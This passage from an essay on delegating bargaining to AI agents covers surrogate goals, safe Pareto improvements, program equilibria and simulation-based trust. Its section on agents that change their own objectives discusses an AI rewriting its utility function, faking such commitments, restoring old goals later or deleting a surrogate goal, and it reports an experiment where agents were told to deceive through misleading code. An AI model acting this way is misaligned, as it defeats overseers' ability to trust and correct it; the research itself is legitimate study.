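A principal may also publish its true instructions and then change them. Suppose firm 1 announces that its agent counts 75% of costs, and firm 2 commits itself to 2.5 units in response. Firm 1's best output under its real costs is then 3.75 units rather than 5. If its owner quietly tells the agent to count full costs, firm 1 earns about 14.1 instead of 12.5. Firm 2 should foresee this and respond to the instructions it expects firm 1's agent to have when the agent acts, regardless of what firm 1 published earlier.

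Fershtman and Judd assumed that owners seldom change their managers' contracts, and that managers would eventually learn one another's incentives by competing repeatedly. This is plausible for executives with multi-year contracts, which an owner can't change without the executive's consent and probably a lawyer. But an owner may be able to change an AI agent's instructions just by editing a file, without the agent's consent. Past behaviour is also a less certain guide to incentives than Fershtman and Judd suggest. If firm 1 keeps making 5 units, its agent may be counting 75% of a cost of 10 or all of a cost of 7.5. Firm 2 can respond the same way in both cases until firm 1's costs or instructions change.

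In Chicken, a principal is most tempted to change its agent's instructions after the other side has dared. Suppose A's agent always dares, but A's principal can overrule it at any time. If B publicly commits itself to daring, A's principal will step in and swerve, because swerving earns it 1 point and daring earns it −9. If B foresees this, A's agent won't deter it from daring. A cautious firm will want to be able to correct or shut down its agent, but it then gives up some of the bargaining power it would have with an agent it couldn't stop. The counterparty should want to know whether the principal can intervene as well as what the agent is trying to achieve.

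Visible and lasting instructions can lead to cooperation instead of aggression. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites a 1991 result by Fershtman, Judd and Ehud Kalai, which shows that players who act through delegates can play a game once and still reach many outcomes that normally require repeated play. These can include cooperative outcomes.

### Which preferences survive

An agent's objective can differ from its principal's even if the principal didn't deliberately choose it. Fershtman and Judd mention that a firm could hire people already known to be aggressive instead of paying people to act aggressively, and a firm could choose among AI models in the same way. If firms keep the models that earn them the most and drop the others, the market will select for certain preferences even if no one designed them.

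Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied this kind of selection in 2007. In their model, players from a large population meet at random and act on their own preferences, but their real payoffs determine which preferences spread. The results depend on whether players can see each other's preferences.

Suppose everyone defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and cooperating alone gives 0. A few newcomers arrive who prefer to cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. If preferences are visible, the newcomers get 1 point against the existing players and 3 with each other. The existing players always get 1, so the newcomers spread. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya prove more generally that when preferences are visible, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient, meaning that no other strategy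 would give a higher average score if everyone adopted it.

If preferences are hidden, the newcomers can't recognise each other, so any that cooperate will mostly meet defectors, get 0 and die out. A stable outcome must then be a Nash equilibrium of the real payoffs, and any equilibrium in which each player would lose by changing only its own action is stable. Even a slight chance of seeing another player's preferences can make an inefficient equilibrium of this kind unstable.

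In Chicken, the efficient outcome is for everyone to swerve and get 3 points. No other outcome is stable when preferences are visible, though the theorem does not guarantee that this one is. This seems to conflict with the earlier result that a principal gains by visibly building a daring agent, but that result concerns a single principal comparing 5 points with what it would otherwise get in one encounter. Selection depends on how whole groups fare over many encounters, including those with their own kind. How well this model of selection fits AI agents is uncertain, because firms also choose AI models for their price, speed and reputation, and a developer can replace a model's preferences overnight in every copy.

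### Agents that change their own objectives

A sufficiently capable agent might change its objective itself rather than wait for its principal or the market to do so. Steve Omohundro suggested in 2008 that an AI could deter attacks by adding to its utility function a desire for revenge even when this harms its other goals, and then revealing it. Researchers who later developed the idea argue that an advanced AI would make such changes whenever it expected them to serve its original utility function better. In their view, this usually requires that the AI care how others treat it and that they can at least partly observe its utility function.

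An AI can do better by the standard of its old utility function if it replaces that function instead of changing only its behaviour, because others respond to both. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one can see that the other would suffer an enormous loss from accepting less than $80, it will probably settle for $20. An agent without that aversion could demand $80 just as firmly, but the other would expect it to give in. If both agents have adopted this aversion, they can't agree and both get nothing, as with two daring agents in Chicken.

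The argument doesn't imply that all capable agents would make themselves honest. Suppose an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids the surrounding fields if it can't tell which it faces. These outcomes are worth 10, 0 and 7 points to the agent. If everyone knows that the agent can't lie, it will say so when its castle is strong, so its silence reveals a weak one, and it averages 5 points. If everyone knows that it can lie, the attacker learns nothing from what it says and raids the fields, so the agent gets 7. But when others know that an agent could make itself honest, they may take its failure to do so as a sign of dishonesty.

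An agent that can change its objective can also be harder to trust. An ordinary agent may keep a promise because breaking it would hurt its reputation. One that can rewrite itself has less to lose, because it could break the promise and then win back its partners by visibly adopting an aversion to lying. It could also arrange for its old utility function to return later, so even counterparties who were sure of what it wants now would have to worry about what it will want in the future.

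The main objection is that the agent must first prove the change, as Omohundro acknowledged. Judged by its old utility function, the agent would do even better if it convinced others that it had changed but didn't change. In the quantity game, a genuine commitment to count 75% of costs earns 12.5, while a false one that the rival believes earns 14.1. In Chicken, an agent that will always dare and one that convincingly pretends it will both get 5 if the other side swerves, but the pretender can still back down if the other side doesn't. An announced change of objective is therefore cheap talk unless others can verify it, for instance by inspecting the agent's code. The argument also assumes that the agent has a distinct utility function it can find and rewrite, and the erratic choices of language models in simple games suggest that current agents may not have one.

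The objection protects counterparties less in games like Chicken, where a threat to dare needs little credibility, so even a doubtful proof could make the other side give way. An agent could also change its objective defensively, by adopting a surrogate goal that draws threats away from what its principal cares about.

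## Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives its agent so that anyone who wants to threaten the agent will target that goal instead of the principal's real interests. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a competitor who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about a business unless the business leaves the local market. The principal can tell the AI agent that runs the business to care as much about the competitor burning $100 as about the competitor spending $100 on the advertisements. The competitor can then threaten to burn the money, which costs the same and puts the same pressure on the agent. If the agent refuses and the competitor carries out the threat, the business is unharmed.

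Suppose leaving the market would cost the principal $400 and the advertisements would do $1,000 of damage. B gives in to 60% of threats, and A carries out half of the threats that B refuses. The principal's average loss per threat is

- 0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 1,000 = $440 if A threatens to advertise
- 0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0 = $240 if A threatens to burn money

A does equally well either way, because in both cases it drives the business out of the market 60% of the time and spends an average of $20 carrying out threats. The surrogate goal doesn't reduce the remaining $240, which is the cost of giving in.

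According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Baumann imagines an agent that comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Someone who would otherwise have threatened to kill the agent can threaten to make the sphere instead.

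Like the aggressive instructions used in strategic delegation, a surrogate goal deliberately makes the agent's objective differ from its principal's. But it leaves the counterparty, A, no worse off, so A has no reason to resist it. If B's principal had instead made B refuse every threat, A would have been worse off and might have retaliated. B's principal also doesn't need to work out how strong its bargaining position is, as it would if it offered A a fixed sum to stay away.

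### What the threatener has to believe

Once A has threatened to burn money, B's principal would like B to refuse, since the burning does no harm. The principal therefore wants A to believe that B has the surrogate goal, whether or not B does. So A can reasonably doubt that B has it, and merely announcing the goal is cheap talk.

If A doesn't believe B has the surrogate goal, A will threaten to advertise. Baumann points out that this is no worse for the principal than if B had no surrogate goal, because B still cares about the advertisements. A takes a bigger risk by believing B has the goal, since a threat to burn money will fail if B doesn't really mind.

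The scheme fails if A has even a small doubt that the goal is genuine. Let s be the probability A assigns to its being genuine. A threat to burn money then works with probability 0.6s and a threat to advertise with probability 0.6, so A prefers to threaten advertising whenever s is below 1. A could tolerate some doubt about B in Chicken, but not here, because the principal has deliberately made the two threats equally effective if the goal is genuine.

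One remedy Oesterheld and colleagues mention is to make the agent less willing to give in to ordinary threats. If B gives in to only 50% of threats to advertise, A prefers threatening to burn money when 0.6s exceeds 0.5, so it only needs to be more than five-sixths sure that the goal is genuine. But if A has never heard of surrogate goals, it will threaten to advertise anyway, and B will refuse more often than its principal originally wanted, raising the principal's average loss from $440 to $450.

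The two threats also have to be equally attractive to A in other respects. Baumann notes that a surrogate goal could lead to more threats, because making a platinum sphere is legal and killing someone is not. If the goal made threats less profitable, threateners might punish agents for adopting it, and would aim the punishment at what the principal really cares about. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the parties usually don't know exactly how attractive the different threats are.

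A could also threaten to do both, to put more pressure on B. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal without an upper limit, so that a threatener who wants more pressure can threaten to burn more money or make a bigger sphere instead. The goal also must not distract the agent from its ordinary work. It could concern something that almost never happens, or the agent could care about it only when someone makes a threat, but the agent would then have to tell threats from ordinary trade, which is hard.

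An agent with a surrogate goal may not want to keep it. The sphere now matters to the agent as much as its life did, so the agent could protect the sphere with a second surrogate goal, or delete the first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently proposed a similar idea, considers this a reason to reject the idea. Baumann thinks the agent could commit itself to leaving its goals alone, though he is unsure how. For A, the risk is that the agent's objective may change after A learns of it but before A relies on it.

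### Two countries and a desert

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off as before, however they would have played the original. Surrogate goals are a special case. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, explain the general idea with two countries that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country appoints a representative, who can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. Each cell of the payoff table lists Country 1's payoff first.

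| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each side is better off with an army, whatever the other does, so both representatives will raise one. That leaves them in the top left quarter of the table, where the game is a form of Chicken. If both demand the desert, they go to war.

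The countries can do better by giving both representatives new instructions. Neither may raise an army, and each must treat a joint demand without armies as worth −3, although it is really worth 1. The representatives now face the same four pairs of numbers as in the top left quarter. If they would have gone to war in the original game, they will both demand the desert in the new one, and each country will get 1 instead of −3. In the other three cases, each country gets what it would have got in the original game.

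Each country's instructions must apply only if the other gives matching ones, because a country that raised an army against an unarmed neighbour would get a payoff of 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the instructions are public and binding. They also show that programs that can read each other's code could enforce the condition.

The countries could instead agree on a lottery for the desert, but they would first have to agree on what each would get without the lottery. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses the game of Chicken to illustrate the problem. If each player expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects 5 points, and no agreement can give 5 to both. Each player also has a reason to claim to expect this even if it doesn't. The new instructions for the desert avoid the dispute because they help the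 countries regardless of what the representatives would have done.

Sometimes one principal can do this alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots choose which of two projects to work on, and the second robot controls a resource that both need. The first robot always does better by stealing from the resource, so the second guards it closely, which slows both down. The first robot's owner can forbid it to steal and have it value each combination of projects as it did when it stole and the second robot guarded. The second robot no longer needs to guard the resource, and the dispute over projects continues as before.

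### Would the agents play the new game in the same way?

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe their assumptions about the representatives as weak. One is that a representative never takes an action when another would be strictly better whatever the other side does. Some language models violate this assumption, as GPT-4o did when it returned the other player's cooperation in Lu and colleagues' experiment. Such behavior could make the change in instructions unsafe. If the two representatives would have left their armies at home without being told to, each country might have got 1 under the original instructions. Under the new ones, one representative might back down to avoid the pretended war and get 0. Reasoning models seem to fit the assumption better, at least in simple games.

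They also assume that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if you can turn one into the other by relabelling the actions, multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant. Han and colleagues' rescaled Prisoner's Dilemmas all had the same structure, yet the models played them differently. The desert game keeps the same scale but changes the story from armies to unarmed envoys. A model trained to avoid violence might demand the desert when it sends envoys but not when it commands an army.

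Even an agent that plays perfectly by its utility function might not take the substituted utilities seriously. A representative who has been told to treat a joint demand as a war may still know that nobody will get hurt. Suppose it privately values the joint demand at d, and let q be its estimate of the chance that the other representative makes a demand. Then

- demanding yields dq + 2(1 − q)
- refraining yields 1 − q

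Demanding is better when q is below 1/(1 − d). If d is −3, as instructed, the threshold is 1/4. If the representative feels less threatened than instructed and puts d at −1, the threshold rises to 1/2, and it will demand much more often than it would have with an army. Its neighbour, which might have got the desert and 2 points, may then have to settle for 1. The change is still likely to help both countries if it prevents wars, but it no longer guarantees that neither will be worse off.

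A principal also has a motive to undo the substitution in secret. If a joint demand is given its true value of 1, demanding is better whatever the other side does. A country could therefore publish the agreed instructions but privately tell its representative that the conflict is harmless. Its neighbour needs to know that the representative really has the substituted objective, just as A needed to know that B minded money being burned.

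Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives have no conflicting incentives, and suggest that the countries could pay them according to the new table. That might work for a human envoy, who would lose money by causing a joint demand, but it is less clear what would work for a language model. Lu and colleagues could not make GPT-4o self-interested by prompting alone, so writing a new utility function into the prompt may not be enough.

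The guarantee is also weaker if both representatives decide at random, because playing two games in the same way then means only that the probabilities are the same. A country that would have won the desert in the original game could lose it in the new one by bad luck. The principals would still prefer the new game on average, but Oesterheld and Conitzer's definition requires the change to be at least as good for everyone with certainty.

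### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) does not use substituted utilities. In its model, each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it acts. One example is a pair of AI assistants arranging a meeting between their principals. The first slot is worth 3 points to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3 respectively, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. This can easily happen if each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way.

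A renegotiating program contains an ordinary program, its default, and a list of better replacements for bad outcomes. It works as follows:

- It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it simply runs its default.
- It works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
- If both programs would replace that outcome with the same better one, it plays its part in the better one. Otherwise it does what its default would have done.

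Two assistants that replace every clash with the third slot will therefore meet and earn 1 point each. This doesn't require assuming that agents play two different games alike, because the programs work out the result of the original defaults. The players can also have definite beliefs about each other, even mistaken ones. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on those beliefs, each player expects to do at least as well with some renegotiating program as with an ordinary one.

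The main condition is that nobody punishes renegotiation. If a program doesn't renegotiate, it must treat B's program exactly as it would treat B's default alone. This seems plausible, but a counterparty might see willingness to renegotiate as weakness and demand more. The model also requires the programs to read each other's code exactly.

Players still have to agree on the replacement. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem. They call an outcome efficient if no other outcome is better for both players, and they show that each player should be willing to renegotiate at least to the point where it gets its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. In the contract version of Chicken, that is 1 point each, compared with −9 each for a crash. Suppose B is sure that A will dare. B gets 1 by swerving, so it gains nothing by daring if the programs turn a crash into 1 point each. If they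 turned a crash into 3 points each, B would dare, and A would get 3 instead of 5. A might therefore refuse a deal that gives each player 3 points after a crash, but it has little reason to refuse one that gives each player 1.

The first deal still carries a risk. If B is unsure what A will do, daring now gives B at least as much as swerving whatever A does, whereas before the deal B should have swerved once the chance of A's daring exceeded one in six. DiGiovanni and colleagues' players take their beliefs about the other side as given when they choose their programs, but in a market where agents meet repeatedly, counterparties might learn that crashes now do less harm and dare more often. If both always dared, each would get 1 point, less than the 2.67 they average when each dares one time in six. Substituted utilities are meant to prevent this by having the agents keep bargaining as if a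 crash were as bad as before.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

An agent's values are hard to show to outsiders, especially when the decision takes place in a person's head. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore looked for commitments that others can check by watching what the players do. Players can put such a commitment in a contract that a court will enforce, and a player that breaks it can lose its reputation.

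Their main device is a token game. Each player secretly writes an action on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. The words matter only because the players have committed beforehand to act in the real game according to what the papers show. Each player writes in their own interest, so neither has to believe that the other has adopted a new objective.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld later added payments between the players. Their example adds an action for B, called Concede, to the contract version of Chicken.

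| | B Dares | B Swerves | B Concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A Dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **A Swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

B would never choose to concede, because swerving is better for it whatever A does. But conceding produces 8 points in total, and no other outcome produces more than 6. The players can share those points if A pays B. They agree to the following token game, which leaves out Concede and changes each remaining payoff v to 0.5v + 2.5.

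| | B writes "Dare" | B writes "Swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **A writes "Dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **A writes "Swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Suppose A writes "Dare" and B writes "Swerve". In the real game, A dares and B concedes, so A gets 8 points and B gets 0. A then transfers 3 points to B, which leaves A with 5 and B with 3. Without the token game, A would have had 5 and B would have had 1. If A writes "Swerve" and B writes "Dare", B still concedes and A transfers 5 points. If both write "Swerve", A transfers 4.

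If both players write "Dare", each must get an expected payoff of −2. A lottery that makes both of them dare with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise achieves this, since (5/12) × (−9) + (7/12) × 3 = −2. The players accept a possible crash because it preserves the original game's incentives. Writing "Dare" yields 5 − 7q and writing "Swerve" yields 4 − q, where q is the chance that the other player writes "Dare", so a player should still write "Swerve" when q exceeds 1/6. If there were no penalty when both wrote "Dare", both players would write it.

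Every entry in the token game is at least as good for both players as the matching entry in the original. A counterparty can therefore agree to the token game without knowing who would have conceded in the original. It can also see afterwards whether B conceded and whether A paid. It still has to assume that players treat the token game like the original, even though the payoffs are now half as far apart. A change of this kind altered the behaviour of the language models in Han and colleagues' experiment. The payments must also be worth as much to the recipient as to the payer.

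### Selling the crash

Without Concede, payments can't improve the contract version of Chicken. Every outcome except the crash already gives the players the maximum total of 6 points, so neither could gain in those outcomes without the other losing. Improving only the crash would change the structure of the game.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the players sell an outsider a security that pays 24 points if both papers say "Dare" and nothing otherwise. If both say "Dare", the players avoid the real crash, collect 6 points between them, and pay out 24, which leaves each with −9 as before. If the buyer expects each player to write "Dare" one time in six, the security is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a point. Splitting that price raises each player's average from 2.67 to 3.

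The buyer would profit from a clash, so it must have no way to influence the players. The players must not commit to aggressive play before the sale, since that would raise the price. They should also not learn the price until they have played, because they could infer from it how likely the buyer thinks a clash is. An outsider who held such a security and also supplied one of the agents would be a serious problem.

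### How often safe improvements exist

To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player, with every payoff drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The table shows how often each method offered a safe improvement, and how often it could help only one of the players.

| Method | Games with a safe improvement (%) | Games in which only one player can gain (%) |
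|---|---|---|
| One agreed outcome | 7.5 | 0 |
| One agreed outcome, with payments | 10.1 | 0 |
| Changed utilities | 6.4 | 0 |
| Changed utilities, with payments | 12.1 | 0 |
| Token game | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Token game, with burning of utility | 10.6 | 2.6 |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3 | 33.0 |

Token games with payments had an average gain almost three times that of the next best method, but most of this lead comes from games in which one player gains and the other merely doesn't lose. If both players must be able to gain, the average falls to about 13%, hardly more than the 12% for changed utilities with payments. A player who can't gain has little reason to sign a complicated contract whose safety rests on assumptions about how agents play. The other player could offer it a fixed fee, but would then risk a loss in outcomes where the new game brings no gain.

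When both players can gain, they may disagree about which improvement to choose. Token games with payments led to a real conflict of this kind in 8.4% of all games, compared with 0.2% for changed utilities without payments. So the method that is easiest to verify can lead to more disagreement. Because the payoffs are random and don't resemble any particular market, the percentages are more useful for comparing the methods than for predicting how often a safe improvement will be available in practice.

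The results also depend on which actions the players can safely rule out. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld also ruled out actions that are always worse than some random mixture of others, every method worked more often, and token games with payments worked 51.6% of the time. A counterparty that assumes more about an agent's rationality will find more opportunities, but it will also lose more if the assumption is wrong.

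### Teaching a language model to mind burnt money

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether a language model can adopt a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they selected and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy an expensive entry in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, at a stated cost to itself. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

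The model advised the target of a threat whether to give in. The researchers asked it about each scenario 20 times to estimate how often it recommended giving in. They wanted this rate for the surrogate threat after their intervention to match the rate for the ordinary threat before the intervention. To measure the gap, they squared the difference between the two rates in each scenario and averaged the results, correcting for random variation. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about three percentage points.

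In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, which would have made the test trivial. Others, including strong models, gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. To get even the ordinary behaviour, the researchers had to tell the models in the prompt to weigh costs and benefits, yield to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones. The experiment shows what the methods can do with agents prepared in this way, and may be a poor guide to an agent that a firm has set up without such care.

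They compared four methods:

- A prompt explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trains the model on examples in which it responds to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure has the model look for a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version. Each step takes place in a separate conversation.
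- A variant of that procedure uses a model fine-tuned for the rewriting.

Fine-tuning brought the responses to surrogate and ordinary threats closest together. The three-step procedure did almost as well and the prompt did much worse, and this ranking was the same for all the models. With GPT-3.5, however, the three-step procedure gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model often refused to rewrite the threats. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 worked better with its own answers than with those of the more capable GPT-4. Neither set of answers mentioned surrogate goals, so the model learned to react to threats to burn money as if they were threats of real harm.

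The prompt's weakness illustrates a risk of substituting utilities. A surrogate threat doesn't harm the user, and Oesterheld and colleagues worried that a model with this information would be less willing to give in. The three-step procedure avoids this problem by hiding the substitution, so that the model's input at the decision step contains only an ordinary threat and no mention of surrogate goals. If the first two steps work perfectly, the last must produce the response the model would give to an ordinary threat. The agent as a whole then behaves as if it had the surrogate goal, although no part of it needs to care about burnt money.

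### Side effects and old models

The agent should behave normally when nobody is threatening it. To test this, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which a model could prevent money from being burned by something other than a threat, such as a bush fire. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The prompt changed them by slightly more than 5 points when the models reasoned before answering and by more than 10 when they didn't. Fine-tuning matched the threats best but had a noticeable side effect, changing choices by about 9 points.

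Models using fine-tuning or the three-step procedure responded to ordinary threats almost as before and did well at ignoring pointless ones. Both methods had little or no effect on scores in tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The prompt was less predictable. It made Claude 3 Opus score much worse on some of these tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but did not lower GPT-4's scores. It did make GPT-4 refuse far more often to respond to a set of statements about goals and personality. Overall, the researchers favour the three-step procedure.

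These models are old. The researchers fine-tuned a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 in April 2024, two years before the paper appeared, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are from the same period. Newer models would probably detect and rewrite surrogate threats more reliably. They might also be better at recognising that burning money is harmless, which could make a plain prompt work worse. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

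The choices were also much simpler than in a real dispute. The model could only give in or refuse, and every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart. A real business could respond to negative advertisements with positive ones, but the matching response to burnt money is unclear. A threat may also affect a third party who would not notice the burning. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest instead measuring how much other agents can extract from an agent with each kind of threat.

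That would add the party missing from the experiment, a threatener who has to decide which threat to make. The 101 scenarios show that a developer can make an agent respond to burnt money much as it responds to real harm, but not that A would find this out or believe it. With the three-step procedure, A would have to know that the detection and rewriting steps are part of the agent's software, and that B's principal hasn't since switched them off.

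## Checking an objective by inspection, simulation or test

If A could read B's software, A could check whether it contained the steps that detect and rewrite surrogate threats. Game theorists study an idealised version of this called the program game, in which principals submit programs that can read each other's code, as the renegotiating programs do. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed what he called program equilibria, in which no principal could do better by submitting a different program.

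### Programs that look for a copy

Suppose both principals in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, so each principal gets 3 points instead of the 1 it would get if both defected. A principal that submitted a different program would get at most 1 point, because the other program would defect, so neither has a reason to switch.

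This equilibrium is fragile, because one extra space in either program would make both defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Both value work on global warming at 2 units per dollar, but each values cleaning up the streets of its own town at 3. If each fund spends its money on its own town, each gets 30,000 units. If both spend it on global warming, each gets 40,000. But the AI systems that manage the funds probably contain different code because their causes differ, so a comparison of their texts would fail even if both were willing to cooperate.

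Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that doesn't need an identical partner. In one version, it cooperates 1% of the time without looking at the other program. The rest of the time, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its action. If two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, but every run has a 1% chance of ending the chain, so the chain lasts 100 runs on average. The last program cooperates, all the others copy that action, and both principals get 3.

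A program that always defects gets 4 points from this opponent 1% of the time and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03. If B's program cooperates with probability r each time it runs, B averages 1.03 + 1.97r, so B does best by always cooperating, however its code is written.

Researchers have also designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that such proofs may be difficult or impossible if the other program is a large neural network, and favours simulation for that reason. Simulation also treats two programs alike if they act alike. However, Oesterheld's program doesn't work in general with three or more players.

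None of these programs refers to a utility function. The simulating program responds the same way whether B's principal wants profit, enjoys cooperating or copied the code from a textbook. The payoffs matter only when the principals decide which programs to submit. A can therefore rely on B's conduct in this game without learning what B would do in any other game.

Copying is riskier in Chicken. If both principals in the contract version submit a program that swerves 1% of the time and otherwise copies the other program, both swerve and get 3. But if B's principal submits a program that always dares, A's program will nearly always dare too, and each side will average about −8.9, whereas A would have got 1 by swerving.

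### Language models that read and write programs

Language models are fairly good at predicting what short programs will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave several models the code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the comments removed and the strategies' names replaced. It was still right 84% of the time when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string, so it was mostly relying on the code's logic. All the models had more trouble with programs that made random choices.

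In a second experiment, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other in ten matches. Between matches, an agent could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive when it helped, including through misleading code. GPT-4o then classified the programs. Only the agents told to deceive regularly wrote programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead, though these agents didn't earn much more than their opponents.

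The code an agent writes can therefore reflect its instructions. But GPT-4o had also read each agent's private description of its strategy, which a counterparty would not normally see. After the first match, the programs used each other's code less and relied more on what had happened in earlier rounds.

A counterparty that can't understand a language model may still be able to read a short program the model has written, as long as that program really controls the action. What the counterparty learns applies only until the model writes a new program.

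### Paying to look

Running another agent's software takes time and money. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) examines what happens when one player can pay to simulate the other. It uses a trust game. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's version of the game, A can give B $10, which triples to $30, and B can then return some of the money. If B returns $15, A gains $5 and B gains $15. But B would rather keep all $30, and if A expects this, A won't give B anything.

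Suppose B returns either $15 or nothing, and A can pay $1 to find out which by simulating B. If A always paid, B would always return the money. A could then save the dollar by trusting B blindly, but B would be tempted to keep the money. There is an equilibrium in which both randomise:

- B keeps the money 10% of the time. Trusting blindly then costs A an average of 0.1 × $10 = $1, exactly the price of a simulation.
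- A simulates half the time and otherwise trusts blindly. B gets $15 by returning the money. By keeping it, B gets $30 half the time and nothing otherwise, for the same average.

A gains $3.50 on average and B gains $15, whereas neither would gain anything without simulation. If the price of simulation fell to 50 cents, B would cheat only 5% of the time, but A would still simulate half the time, because that rate depends only on how much B gains by cheating. If the price rose above $3.33, A would do better to keep its $10. Even when simulation is cheap, there is another equilibrium in which A expects B to cheat and therefore neither invests nor pays to simulate.

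The simulation in this model reveals B's exact action, even when B chooses at random. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so A might learn only how likely B is to keep the money. A breaks even on its investment if that probability is one in three. B could therefore keep the money with a slightly lower probability and average almost $20, leaving A with almost no profit to pay for the simulation. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) studies this kind of uncertainty. It notes that a principal who wants the other side's trust might make their robot easier to understand, or even subsidise the simulation.

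### When looking does harm

In the contract version of Chicken, being able to simulate B for free can leave A worse off. If B knows that A will simulate it, B can safely dare, because A will see this and swerve, getting only 1 point. A would do better if B knew that A couldn't simulate it.

Simulation can also hurt both sides. Kovařík and colleagues describe two people who could start a profitable business together and keep the earnings in an account that one of them protects with a password. If the other can simulate the choice of password, they can steal the money. The person choosing the password foresees this and turns down the business, so both miss out on the profit.

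A simulation is also useless if the other side supplies fake code or changes the real code afterwards. The principal may not want to reveal its code, which could contain trade secrets. The agent must not be able to tell a simulation from the real interaction, or it could return the money in the simulation and keep it in reality.

An agent that can't tell whether it is in a simulation has a reason to behave well. When B holds $30, for example, it may be in a simulation that A is using to decide whether to invest. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends this idea to two agents who watch a simulation of their own Prisoner's Dilemma before they play it. One simulation doesn't get them to cooperate, because agents who have just watched it know that they are real and defect. But suppose the simulated agents also watch a simulation first, and so on,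 with a 1% chance at each level that no further simulation starts. The game then works like an infinitely repeated one, in which both can cooperate. As in repeated games, however, one agent can use the threat of defection to force unfair terms on the other.

### Secrets with conditions attached

Inspecting an agent can reveal more than its principal wants to share. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 100 points, each side would lose 10 points by fighting, and Country 2 would win 80% of the time with a strong army but 20% with a weak one. Country 2 would then settle for 70 points if its army is strong and 10 if it is weak. Country 1 thinks there is only a 10% chance that the army is strong, so it does better on average by offering 10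 points than 70. If the army is in fact strong, Country 2 rejects the offer and they go to war.

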